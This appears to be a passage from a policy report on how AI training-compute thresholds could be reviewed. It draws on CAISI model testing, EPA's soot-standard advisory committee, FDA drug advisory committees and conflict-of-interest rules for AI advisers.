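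NIST's announcement mentions neither training compute nor a right for CAISI to publish. A developer can therefore cooperate fully without the public learning how its model compares with a threshold.

The White House order of June 2026 added a second route, under which developers can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days to models whose hacking ability exceeds a classified threshold. They may ask whether a model still under development qualifies. Confidentiality and trade-secret protections would apply, and the order forbids reading these provisions as a licensing requirement. The order gives NIST a role in designing the wider framework but does not list it among those the director of the National Security Agency must consult when setting the threshold.

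The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The government would answer that publishing a test of hacking ability could help attackers, or help developers train their models to pass it. That is a reason to keep the test questions secret, but it does not explain why the procedure must be secret too.

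The White House finished the voluntary AI testing framework in August but did not release the document, the test measures or the starting date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

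Anthropic has offered outside evaluators more freedom than the government's testers now appear to have. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised them desks, badges and permissions close to those of the company's own risk staff. Constantin reports that they would be free to publish their findings. But the company can withdraw this promise, and it chooses whom to invite.

The UK's AI Security Institute also depends on voluntary access, but it has about eight times CAISI's budget. In late 2024 the two jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and then published the results, which shows that governments can make joint testing of unreleased models public. CAISI still runs many of its evaluations on Inspect, software that the British institute developed. However, UK law sets no compute threshold, so the British institute has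 no domestic threshold to help revise.

### A model that outsiders could not test

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

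Government benchmarks from the same summer could not have detected an ability of this kind. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested five models on three sets of problems from advanced school competitions. Every model scored at least 95% on every set, so GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview looked almost equal. Three months later, an unreleased model was making progress on problems that professional mathematicians had not solved.

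Mathematicians could check the manuscripts without using the model, because whether a proof is correct does not depend on who wrote it. The manuscripts did not show whether the model could write malicious software or how many operations its training took. OpenAI also chose what to post, so the papers are evidence of the model's best work in one subject. CAISI has evaluated unreleased models before and may have tested this one privately under its agreement with OpenAI, but outsiders cannot tell. The 30-day window in the White House order would not have guaranteed a test, because it counts back from the date when a developer plans to share a model with trusted partners, and a model that stays inside the company has no such date.

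Unreleased models also affect where a relative threshold should lie. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest known training run will be too low if a developer has privately trained a much larger model, and the regulator will then supervise models that its rule is meant to exempt. A regulator more concerned about harm could draw a different lesson from the private model, because only its developer knows what more training makes possible.

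### Could these results move a compute threshold?

CAISI publishes models' ability scores but not the number of operations used to train them. Suppose two models both score 800, but model A took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and model B took 6 × 10^25. A threshold of 10^26 would cover A and miss B, although they are equally capable. If officials found many models like B, and safety tests showed that those models were dangerous, officials would have a good case for lowering the threshold, but they could not tell A from B using the scores alone.

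CAISI could fix this without exact figures. Developers could tell it which band a model falls into, such as 10^25 to 10^26 operations, and it could publish the band beside the score. For Chinese models whose developers do not cooperate, officials could publish estimates with margins of error. Erben and colleagues found an average 1.4-fold gap between estimation methods, which is small enough to place a model in a tenfold band unless it falls near an edge.

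The choice of models would still limit what the results could prove. Since September 2025, CAISI has published evaluations focused on six Chinese models, several chosen because they were China's strongest. A case for raising a threshold needs dozens of clean results from models just above it, and CAISI has published far fewer.

CAISI's work is better suited to finding models that a threshold misses. Chinese developers with limited access to chips have strong reasons to build capable models with less computation, and CAISI can download their models without asking permission. If GLM-5.2 was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, its cyber results would give the European Commission a reason to consider designating it individually. The report also shows how a test of company size can miss a capable developer. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, well below the $500 million at which California's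 heavier duties begin, so it would not owe them this year even if GLM-5.2 had been trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The tests cover some dangers much better than others. ExploitBench measures whether a model can build an attack. CAISI's biology test measures whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct, so a model that confidently gives useless instructions could look more dangerous than one that gives a short, accurate answer. A regulator could cite the cyber results as evidence of a dangerous ability, but it would need other tests before relying on the biology results.

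Test results that stay classified are of little use for changing a public threshold. Federal officials can act on them privately, but a California legislator cannot cite them in a debate over the 10^26 threshold, and companies cannot dispute them. The Commission also could not defend a new EU threshold in court with an American test result it was not allowed to disclose.

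## Air-quality standards: a science committee that reviews numbers every five years

The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits for six common pollutants and review them every five years, with advice from a committee of outside scientists. If the EPA's Administrator departs from that advice in any important respect, the agency must publish its reasons. Most of the evidence consists of published health studies, which outsiders can read and dispute, unlike CAISI's classified results.

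Because the committee is influential, its membership is contested. Each of the last three administrations has either restricted who may serve or dismissed the members.

### How a review works

The Act tells the Administrator to set each limit at the level "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". EPA (2024) divides a review into planning, assessment and decision phases, which contain these steps:

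| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Plan | EPA staff consult scientists and the public, then publish a schedule and the main scientific questions |
| Science assessment | Staff evaluate the research and judge which health effects the pollutant causes |
| Risk and exposure assessment | Staff estimate how many people breathe the pollutant at different levels, and how much harm a new limit would prevent |
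| Policy assessment | Staff set out which limits the evidence could support |
| Committee's letter | The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee advises the Administrator whether to change the limit, and to what |
| Proposal and comment | The Administrator publishes a proposed limit, a summary of the committee's advice and the reasons for any important difference; anyone may comment |
| Final rule | The Administrator decides, answers the main comments and explains any remaining difference |

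The risk assessment turns study results into numbers that a decision-maker can compare. Suppose 8,000 people die each year in a city, and studies link each extra microgram (a millionth of a gram) of soot per cubic metre of air with 0.6% more deaths. Cutting the concentration from 12 micrograms to 9 would prevent about 144 deaths a year.

The Administrator appoints the committee's seven members, who must include a member of the National Academy of Sciences, a physician and a representative of state air agencies. *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Andrew Wheeler* (2020), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, describes the general rules for such bodies. These bodies must announce their meetings, open them to the public, keep minutes and publish their records, and their membership must be "fairly balanced" in viewpoint.

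The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the Administrator may not consider cost when setting a limit, and lower courts have since held that the Administrator also may not consider whether a region can meet it. States consider cost and feasibility later, when they write plans to clean up their air. Scientific evidence alone cannot determine the limit, though, because the Supreme Court regards fine particles as harmful at any concentration above zero. The Administrator has to judge how much risk to allow. AI regulators face a similar problem, since models gain ability gradually as training compute grows, with no natural break at 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

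### From 12 micrograms to 9

Fine particles, a main component of soot, are up to 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre wide. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, lists heart attacks, irregular heartbeat and aggravated asthma among the problems linked to particle pollution. The main limit applies to the average concentration over a year, and EPA averages three years of readings to decide whether an area meets it. EPA set that limit at 12 micrograms per cubic metre in 2012. Reviews are due every five years, but EPA didn't finish the next one until 2020.

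The D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) describes how the committee failed to agree in 2020. Some members wanted to keep the limit at 12 because they saw substantial uncertainty in the studies linking fine particles to deaths. Others wanted a lower limit because recent studies had found harm in places where the air was already cleaner than 12. Administrator Andrew Wheeler sided with the members who wanted no change. He averaged the mean pollution levels reported in the main US studies, which gave 13.5, and kept the limit at 12 because it was below that average.

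President Biden's EPA reopened the question in June 2021. In May 2022 its staff published a supplement to the existing science assessment, covering newer studies. A largely new committee agreed unanimously that 12 was too high. A majority recommended a limit between 8 and 10, and a minority recommended one between 10 and 11. In March 2024 Administrator Michael Regan chose 9. He started from 9.3, the lowest long-term average in the key US studies, and went slightly below it.

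Some of the change came from new evidence, including the study with the 9.3 average, and the rest came from interpreting the studies differently. Suppose four studies find harm in populations that breathe average concentrations of 10, 12, 14 and 18. Wheeler's method would support a limit of 12, because the average of the four is 13.5. Regan's method would put the limit just below 10. Both calculations are correct, and the studies don't determine which one to use. A regulator setting an AI threshold would likewise have to choose whether to base it on the typical dangerous model or the smallest one.

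Industry groups argued that EPA's reasoning supported a limit of 10. The agency had found that a limit up to 15–18% above a study's average would generally keep exposures below that average, and 18% above the lowest average, 9.3, is 11.0. Regan answered that a limit below the lowest average would also protect people who live where the air is dirtiest. The judges accepted that the evidence allowed this judgement, though it also allowed others.

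The committee's advice may have changed because of its new members or because of the new studies. Two people served on both committees, and one of them had supported 12 in 2020 but later concluded that it was inadequate. One person's change of mind is modest evidence that the new studies made the difference.

### When the agency stopped defending its limit

Industry groups and a coalition of states challenged the new limit in court. In November 2025 EPA, again under President Trump, asked the court to strike down its own rule. Vargas describes this as part of a wider effort to avoid the normal procedure for changing a rule. If the judges had agreed, the limit would have gone back to 12 without a new science assessment, a committee letter or public comment. A duty to explain departures from expert advice doesn't help much if an agency can drop a limit by refusing to defend it in court.

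On 26 June 2026 the D.C. Circuit unanimously rejected the request and upheld the limit. EPA and the challengers had argued that every revision needs the "thorough review" that the Act requires every five years. The court held that this requirement applies only to the five-year review, and that EPA may revise a limit sooner by examining the most relevant evidence. Requiring the full process each time would stop the agency from responding promptly to new science. Any revision must still protect public health and rest on a reasoned explanation.

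The states had also claimed that concern for climate change and environmental justice had tainted the decision. The judges found no support for this in the record, and noted that the states didn't accuse the committee, whose advice Regan had followed, of improper motives. An independent committee can therefore protect a regulator against accusations of political motives.

The ruling also helps an administration that wants looser limits. The law firm Bracewell (2026) points out that the current EPA may now revise a limit early without a full review.

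The limit of 9 stands for now. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026) reports that in July a federal court in California gave EPA until 6 February 2027 to identify the areas that exceed it. States and industry petitioned the Supreme Court in August, and *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026) reports that the Court had not decided those petitions by mid-November. On 2 October EPA told the states how it would classify areas, but added that it did not think the limit should take effect.

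Even after a limit is set, people can dispute the measurements. Jones reports that a type of monitor common in the south and east may give readings that are too high, and that states may ask EPA to exclude biased data. If a monitor reads 5% high and shows 9.4, the true figure is just under the limit of 9, and the area complies. Developers near an AI threshold can make the same kind of argument about how to count operations, where the margin of error is larger.

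### The fight over the committee's seats

The committee's panels worked quietly for almost thirty years after Congress created it in 1977, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards and Sound Science*. By 2008 the committee was openly criticising several of EPA's decisions. A lawyer argues on the legal site Mondaq that following the committee's advice is necessary and sufficient for a limit to survive in court, and suggests that this may be why membership has become so political. An Administrator who wants a different limit must either justify departing from the advice to sceptical judges or appoint different advisers.

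In October 2017 Administrator Scott Pruitt barred anyone who held an EPA research grant from the agency's advisory committees. In *Administrator Pruitt Issues Directive to Ensure Independence, Geographic Diversity & Integrity* (2017), EPA defended the directive by calculating that members of three committees had received more than $77 million in grants over three years while serving. The concern is reasonable, because a scientist who depends on an agency's money may hesitate to contradict it. But Pruitt exempted state, tribal and local agencies that also depend on EPA grants.

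The directive made scientists with EPA grants give up either their grants or their committee seats, but it let employees of companies that EPA regulates, such as steelmakers, serve. Federal ethics rules had let both groups advise on general questions, such as a national limit, but not on matters that specifically affected their own employer or grant. Briefs described by Harvard Law School (2020) argued that the ban would exclude leading experts, because EPA awards its grants competitively and directs them toward emerging questions. The new rosters had more members from industry and state governments and fewer university researchers, according to SEJ's *EPA*, a news summary from an association of environmental journalists.

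The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *DC Circuit Weighs in on EPA’s Science Mandates* describes three lawsuits brought by scientists and campaign groups. A federal judge in New York ruled against EPA in February 2020 and struck out the ban on grant holders in April. The same month, the appeals court in Washington revived a second case that a lower court had dismissed. It held that EPA had not explained why it was abandoning a policy meant to give it the best scientific advice, or how the change would affect its duty to rely on good science. The judges said the issue was the explanation, not whether the ban had shrunk the pool of experts. Neither court's decision prevents EPA from trying again with better reasons.

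EPA also cut the committee's specialist help. The committee's seven members could not cover toxicology, statistics, medicine and atmospheric chemistry in depth, so they had relied on a larger panel for each pollutant. In October 2018, while trying to finish the particle review by the end of 2020, EPA disbanded the panel of about 20 experts on particles. In April 2019 the committee asked EPA to bring back the panel or appoint a similar one, but EPA provided a pool of consultants instead. The dismissed experts met without EPA in October 2019 and recommended a limit between 8 and 10. A majority of the official committee recommended the same range in 2022.

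New administrations then began dismissing the whole committee. In 2021 Regan removed all seven members, which The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees* called an unusual step, though two of them returned on the new committee. In January 2025, days into Trump's second term, EPA dismissed the Biden-era members. According to E&E News' *Zeldin rebuilds Science Advisory Board*, Regan wanted to "reverse deficiencies" in the earlier appointments, and the acting Administrator in 2025 wanted advice "consistent with its legal obligations". Both reasons are general enough that any new administration could reuse them.

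The seats stayed empty for about fourteen months, so EPA had no committee when it asked the judges to strike down the limit. It had 64 nominees for the seven places, according to Reilly (2025), in *Zeldin to choose new slate of air advisers*. EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members* (2026) lists those chosen in March:

- Tony Cox, a consultant, as chair;
- two employees of state environmental agencies;
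- an employee of the steelmaker Nucor and one of Orion Engineered Carbons;
- a retina surgeon;
- the head of a statistics firm.

*Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* (Reilly and Guillén, 2026) reports that none of the appointees is an academic researcher, although academics usually fill most of the seats and many were nominated. Cox also chaired the divided committee of 2020. The Nucor employee manages the company's environmental permits, according to *EPA Appoints New CASAC*, in which the manufacturers' association NAM welcomes the appointments. In *NAS Welcomes EPA Appointments to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee*, the National Association of Scholars expects Cox and another member, Stanley Young, to improve EPA's policy. The association is an advocacy group with ties to both men, and is not the National Academy of Sciences.

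These appointments don't meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of regulatory capture. The committee has not yet moved any limit, and manufacturers welcomed the appointments, but that doesn't show they arranged them. The reviews of lead, ozone and nitrogen oxides now under way will be a better test. If the committee recommends looser limits, readers can compare its reasons with the published studies.

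The Administrator has less freedom in choosing EPA's pesticide panel, which also has seven members. They must come from a list of 12 people nominated by the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. An Administrator can still choose the seven friendliest nominees, but cannot appoint anyone whom neither agency nominated.

### What would carry over to an AI threshold

The duty to explain departures from expert advice would be easy to copy. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 has such a duty, but a short clause in either law could require a published response to the advisers. It would work only if the advisers were hard to replace, since the Commission, like the Administrator, appoints the experts who advise it.

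A fixed review date is useful too, because it requires a decision even when nobody in power wants one. Article 51(3) sets no review date, and the EU's planned review of its threshold has been delayed since 2025.

The ban on considering costs suits AI thresholds less well. A soot limit describes air that is safe enough to breathe, which doesn't depend on a company's expenses. An AI threshold determines who must run tests and write reports, so the burden on developers of harmless models matters when setting it. Regulators could still follow the American order and publish what the evidence shows about danger before hearing arguments about cost.

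The greatest difference between air-quality and AI standards is access to evidence. Government monitors measure the air, and researchers can compare the readings with health records without industry's permission. Industry-funded advisers can dispute those studies but can't withhold them. AI developers, by contrast, can withhold most of the evidence about their models. No public data connect each tenfold increase in training compute with a measured increase in harm, so nobody can yet produce an AI equivalent of the figure of 0.6% more deaths per microgram. An AI committee modelled on EPA's would therefore need a right to obtain company data, which is closer to how drug regulators' advisory committees work.

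Rules about which evidence counts could also have opposite effects in the two fields. During Trump's first term, EPA proposed to restrict its use of studies whose data weren't accessible. Much health research relies on confidential medical records, so the rule would have excluded independent studies that supported tighter limits. A federal court threw out the final version in February 2021. In AI, the same rule would mostly exclude what companies report about their own models, which would weaken an argument for a higher threshold based on unpublished tests.

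Air-quality evidence also stays useful longer than evidence about AI. A microgram of soot does about the same harm today as it did ten years ago, so EPA could keep relying on a 2019 assessment and add a supplement. AI training methods improve every year, so a safety test of a 2024 model is weak evidence about the safety of a 2026 model trained with the same number of operations.

Five years is much too long between reviews of AI thresholds. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the largest runs would become about 1,000 times larger in that time. Even the faster revision of the soot limit took 33 months from announcement to final rule, during which training compute would have grown about 45-fold. Legislators could keep the supplement and shorten the schedule. A standing committee could update only the evidence on models near the threshold once or twice a year, and every third year conduct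 a full review of whether to use training compute at all.

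## Drug approval: outside experts judging company data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs, and nearly all the evidence comes from the company seeking approval. The FDA's outside advisers judge trials that the manufacturer paid for and ran, which puts them closer to the position of an AI regulator than air-quality advisers are, since those advisers judge published studies that industry can't withhold. The FDA can rely on company evidence because it can check it and can refuse a drug until the company supplies enough. Its outside experts only advise, and the agency has consulted them much less since 2025.

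### What the company must hand over

A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send the FDA its trial plan, and the agency can stop a trial that looks unsafe. To win approval, the company must then provide "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies that the drug works. This has traditionally meant two trials that compare the drug with a placebo or another treatment. The company names its main measure of success in advance, so it can't pick whichever measure looks best after seeing the results.

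The application includes data on individual patients as well as averages, so FDA statisticians can redo the company's analysis. Suppose a company reports that 120 of 200 patients improved on its drug, against 100 of 200 on a placebo. The patient records show that another 40 people started the drug but quit because of side effects. If the statisticians count them as failures, 120 of 240 patients improved on the drug, the same share as on the placebo.

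Inspectors can also visit the hospitals that ran a trial and compare their records with the application. In November 2026 the FDA rejected, for the second time, a cell therapy from the company Capricor for heart disease caused by Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting condition. *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy* (Wu, 2026) reports that the agency accused Capricor of "serious data integrity violations". A regulator that saw only company summaries would be unlikely to find such violations.

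### How a committee meeting runs

The FDA doesn't have to consult outside experts about a drug, but it usually does for important new types of medicine or difficult decisions, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. The agency has more than 30 advisory committees. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, describes two that review opioid painkillers. Each has 11 core voting members, one of whom represents consumers. Each may also have an industry representative, who can't vote and is exempt from the conflict-of-interest rules.

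Before an advisory committee meeting, the FDA publishes briefing documents from the company and from FDA staff. At the meeting, an official reads out the members' financial conflicts, and the company presents its case. FDA reviewers then present their own analysis, which may contradict the company's. After members of the public speak, the committee discusses the agency's questions and usually votes. The FDA publishes a transcript within 90 days.

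The agency keeps trade secrets, such as manufacturing methods, out of the published documents and can close a meeting to protect them, though it rarely does. Daval, Teng and colleagues found only two closed meetings among the 409 that the drug committees held between 2010 and 2021 (*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, 2023). They also note that open meetings can reveal trial results that would otherwise stay confidential. Outsiders can therefore see how well a drug worked without learning how to make it. An AI regulator could similarly publish a model's safety results while keeping the details of its training confidential.

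### How often the agency follows the vote

Daval and colleagues compared the committees' votes with what the FDA did next. By November 2022 the agency's action matched the majority vote in 262 of 298 cases, or 88%. The figures for new drugs show when it disagreed:

| Committee's vote on a new drug | Approved within a year | Approved by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 | 142 of 147 |
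| Against approval | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |

The last column leaves out votes that a later vote replaced. In the first year, the FDA went against favourable and unfavourable votes at similar rates. Over a longer period, it approved a third of the drugs that its advisers had opposed. Companies may have produced better evidence in the meantime, so many of these approvals may not have been simple overrulings. But the agency seldom asked the committee to reconsider. Whenever it did, the committee favoured the drug and the FDA approved it.

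A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the experts changed the agency's mind. Daval and colleagues point out that members may predict the FDA's decision, or that the FDA may organise a committee to favour the decision it wants. It could do this by appointing temporary members for a single meeting. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* tested this possibility with 88 meetings, at which about half the voters were temporary. The majority view of the temporary members matched the FDA's action 87.5% of the time, and that of the permanent members 80.7%. The gap could easily be due to chance, so the study is weak evidence that the agency packs its committees.

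A larger weakness is that the FDA chooses which drugs to send to a committee, so it can avoid outside advice even if it follows all the advice it receives. Committees reviewed more than half of new drugs before approval in 2010 but only 6% in 2021.

### Do financial ties change votes?

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) studied the transcripts of 221 FDA drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for fuller disclosure. Committee members and voting consultants declared a financial tie to an affected company in 28% of their appearances. The agency excluded members from a meeting in only about 1% of cases.

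The researchers then recalculated the votes at 43 meetings without the members who had conflicts of interest. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight. Some of that change is arithmetic, because removing any three members from a 12 to 0 vote cuts the margin from 12 to 9. Excluding the members with conflicts never reversed a committee's recommendation.

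Comparing individuals within the same meeting is a better test. Members with any conflict of interest were about 10% more likely to vote for the drug, so if 50 out of 100 members without ties supported a drug, about 55 out of 100 with ties would. Ties to competing companies had a clearer effect than ties to the drug's own maker (the sponsor), but only 11 meetings were suitable for studying sponsor ties, which was too few to be conclusive.

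Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, used much more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Members with ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour as members without ties, and those who served on advisory boards for the sponsor alone had about five times the odds. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not vote significantly differently from members without ties. If a member without ties had a 50% chance of supporting the sponsor, these ratios imply a 60% chance for a member with only sponsor ties and 83% for a member who served only on the sponsor's advisory board.

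Money isn't the only possible explanation for these associations. A company may recruit a doctor to its board because the doctor already believes in its drug. The doctor's vote would then look bought even if the payment didn't affect it. Either way, the sponsor's board members are a poor source of independent advice.

Financial conflicts can also decide a particular vote even when their average effect is small. Lurie and colleagues describe a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, outside their sample, where members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the votes of the members who had taken fees, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

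Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest can leave a committee with less expertise. Cooper and Riskind (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that the committees' average expertise fell sharply after an act of Congress effectively removed such members. Votes for approval rose, contrary to what reformers would have expected. Members' expertise explained their votes better than their financial ties did.

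### Ties that the voting studies miss

Companies can also reach a committee through the people who speak for patients. At the meetings in Lurie's study, at least 37% of public speakers had a conflict of interest, and companies had flown speakers in on 47 occasions. *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, describes a hearing on a Sprout Pharmaceuticals drug at which many of the speakers who supported approval had received travel funding or other money from Sprout, or belonged to a coalition campaigning for the drug.

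Patient and consumer representatives also sit on the committees. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, checked the 234 voting meetings that drug committees held from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that drug companies funded. At 11%, the funders included the sponsor of the drug under review. The study didn't measure whether these ties affected votes. An AI regulator would be mistaken to count every non-profit as a counterweight to industry, since industry may fund some of them.

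### Waivers

Federal law generally bars advisers from taking part in a meeting that could affect their own finances or those of close family. The FDA may waive the rule if the need for the adviser's expertise outweighs the conflict, or if the interest is too small to affect the adviser's judgement. In 2007 Congress told the agency to cut its rate of waivers by a quarter over five years, but it dropped that requirement in 2012. The FDA must still publish the type and size of the interest and the reasons for the waiver at least 15 days before the meeting.

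Waivers are now rare in the committees that GAO examined. The FDA held 17 opioid meetings between June 2018 and May 2025 and invited an average of 29 members to each. It recused members 15 times and granted one financial waiver, which was public. It also gave seven authorisations to members with "appearance issues", relationships that might make a reasonable person doubt their impartiality. These were not public, and FDA officials say that ethics regulations generally prohibit the agency from publishing them.

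GAO also found that the agency had still not finalised guidance on how it judges financial conflicts, more than 13 years after a law required it. Publishing individual waivers helps less if outsiders can't tell whether the agency applies the same standard each time.

### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, clears amyloid plaques, the protein deposits found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped two large trials of identical design in March 2019 because an early analysis predicted that both would fail. Once later data were included, patients on the highest dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial showed no benefit.

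The FDA took the drug to its committee in November 2020. The agency and Biogen had written one joint briefing document instead of separate ones. The FDA's clinical reviewer supported the drug, but its statistician did not. Ten of the eleven voting members said the successful trial could not serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain.

In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab on a different ground, its removal of plaque. The agency used accelerated approval, which lets it rely on a substitute measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, provided the company runs another trial afterwards. FDA officials had told the committee that they were not using plaque in this way, so its members had never voted on this argument. Three members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues. In a 2022 report, congressional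 investigators criticised the agency's unusually close collaboration with Biogen. Biogen announced in early 2024 that it would stop selling the drug.

The committee's public meeting let outsiders see that the evidence was weak, which is partly why the approval became a scandal, but it didn't stop the FDA from changing its argument after the vote. A duty to explain departures from expert advice, as in the Clean Air Act, would probably not have helped, since the FDA did publish its reasons. A rule requiring the FDA to bring any new ground for a decision back to the committee would have been more useful.

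The same thing could happen with an AI threshold. Suppose the European Commission asked its scientific panel whether test results justified raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, and the panel advised against it. The Commission could still raise the threshold on the grounds that 10^25 FLOP no longer singled out the leading models, a question it had not asked the panel.

The case meets part of Carpenter and Moss's definition of regulatory capture, because Biogen acted to win the approval and the FDA decided in its favour against the advice of the agency's experts. But patients desperate for any treatment also pressed for the drug, and some FDA officials believed the data supported it. Working closely with Biogen may have shaped that belief without anyone acting in bad faith.

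### The committees since 2025

In April 2025 the FDA announced that it would keep employees of the companies it regulates off its advisory committees where the law allowed. BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won’t ‘Move the Needle Much’* explains why the effect would be small. Industry representatives already had no vote, and a 1997 law appears to require them on some committees. The new policy did not cover voting scientists who take industry money.

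In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he wanted to stop asking committees to vote on individual drugs. He considered the meetings redundant because the agency had begun publishing the letters in which it rejects applications. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, objected that the letters explain decisions already made, whereas meetings let outsiders comment beforehand. In July 2026 RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, a bulletin for regulatory professionals, reported pressure on the agency to pause publication of the letters.

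Tidmarsh left that autumn, but meetings had already become scarce. In *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*, Lawrence (2026) counts 14 meetings across all committees in 2025, down from 38 the year before. An FDA official told reporters that meetings are slow and costly and that panelists "do not do their homework". Three agency officials said the White House now has to approve new members, which career staff used to do.

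The FDA also disagreed with its advisers more often in 2025. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports a count by the investment bank Jefferies of three departures in seven decisions, compared with a rate of 16% from 2020 to 2024. Two were approvals after a negative vote, and one was a rejection after a positive vote. The sample is small, and at the old rate three or more departures would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

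FDA Commissioner Marty Makary held "expert panels" on subjects such as hormone therapy, whose participants largely shared his views. FDA officials told GAO that the law on advisory committees doesn't cover these panels.

FDA drug advisory committees resumed meeting in spring 2026 after a nine-month gap, according to BioSpace's *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'*. At one of two July meetings with very different results, outside experts narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides, unapproved drugs popular with supporters of Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, notes that substantive evidence of their benefits and safety was lacking. Perrone (2026), in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*, reported in June that some panelists promoted the products, and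 RAPS reported that FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest.

Less than a week later, an FDA committee decided that Capricor had not proved the benefits of its Duchenne cell therapy (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). The FDA had cancelled an earlier meeting on the therapy in 2025. After consulting the committee, the agency made a decision in November that matched the committee's advice.

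The FDA began a nationwide search for new committee members and consumer representatives in September (FDA, 2026). Whether this restores independent advice depends on who selects them. The agency's leadership is also unsettled. Gardner (2026) reports in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* that some analysts expect the agency to have no full-time chief for the rest of President Trump's term.

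### How far the comparison with AI holds

A drug company can't sell a drug until it proves that the drug works and is safe enough, so doubt counts against the company, and withholding data keeps the drug off the market. An AI developer whose model falls below a threshold doesn't have to prove that the model is safe, so it may be able to keep the threshold where it wants it by withholding data. AI thresholds are used to classify models before anyone has tested them, and developers above a threshold owe extra duties without anyone having proved their models dangerous.

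The drug procedure fits better when a provider contests its classification under Article 52 of the AI Act, because the provider then bears the burden of proof. The AI Office could borrow the FDA's format for disputed cases. The provider would present its tests, officials would present their own, and scientific panel members without ties to the provider would question both in public before advising the Commission.

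A regulator could also treat companies that want a higher threshold like drug sponsors, and specify in advance the tests that their models between the old and new thresholds must pass. Suppose 30 models fall in that range and these companies made 12 of them. Even if the tests showed that all 12 were harmless, the regulator would have no results for the other 18, whose developers might not want to help. A drug application doesn't have this problem, because the evidence and the decision concern the same drug.

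Evidence about a drug also stays valid longer, because pharmacies sell the same molecule that patients took in the trial, whereas a model can gain abilities after it is tested. Doctors can usually agree on what counts as success against a disease, such as longer survival, but AI researchers have no comparable agreement on which test result makes a model safe enough to exempt.

A lower threshold has no natural sponsor, because developers just below the current one would be funding evidence that would increase their own duties. A regulator that relied on applicants for its evidence would therefore receive a well-documented case for raising the threshold and little independent evidence for lowering it, unless it funded that research itself.

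## Conflict-of-interest and job-move rules for AI advisers

The federal law that can keep an FDA adviser out of a vote also binds the US officials who test AI models. It focuses on financial interests. A former employee of a developer may join the government, but commits a crime by working there on a decision that would affect shares they still own. The EU has separate rules for its scientific panel, which focus on advisers' contracts and bar anyone from serving while they work for an AI provider. Under both systems, an outside expert can advise on an AI threshold and soon afterwards take a job with a company the threshold affects.

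### Who may sit on the EU panel

Article 68 of the AI Act and Implementing Regulation 2025/454 ban members from having ties to providers. The ban covers contracts that could affect a member's independence. Because it applies to providers of AI systems as well as general-purpose models, it could exclude a paid adviser to a firm that sells recruitment software, not just an adviser to OpenAI.

Applicants had to be free of industry ties when they applied, but the European Commission's call for applications set no minimum time since their last job in the industry. The members include Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024, and Jacob Hilton, who also used to work there.

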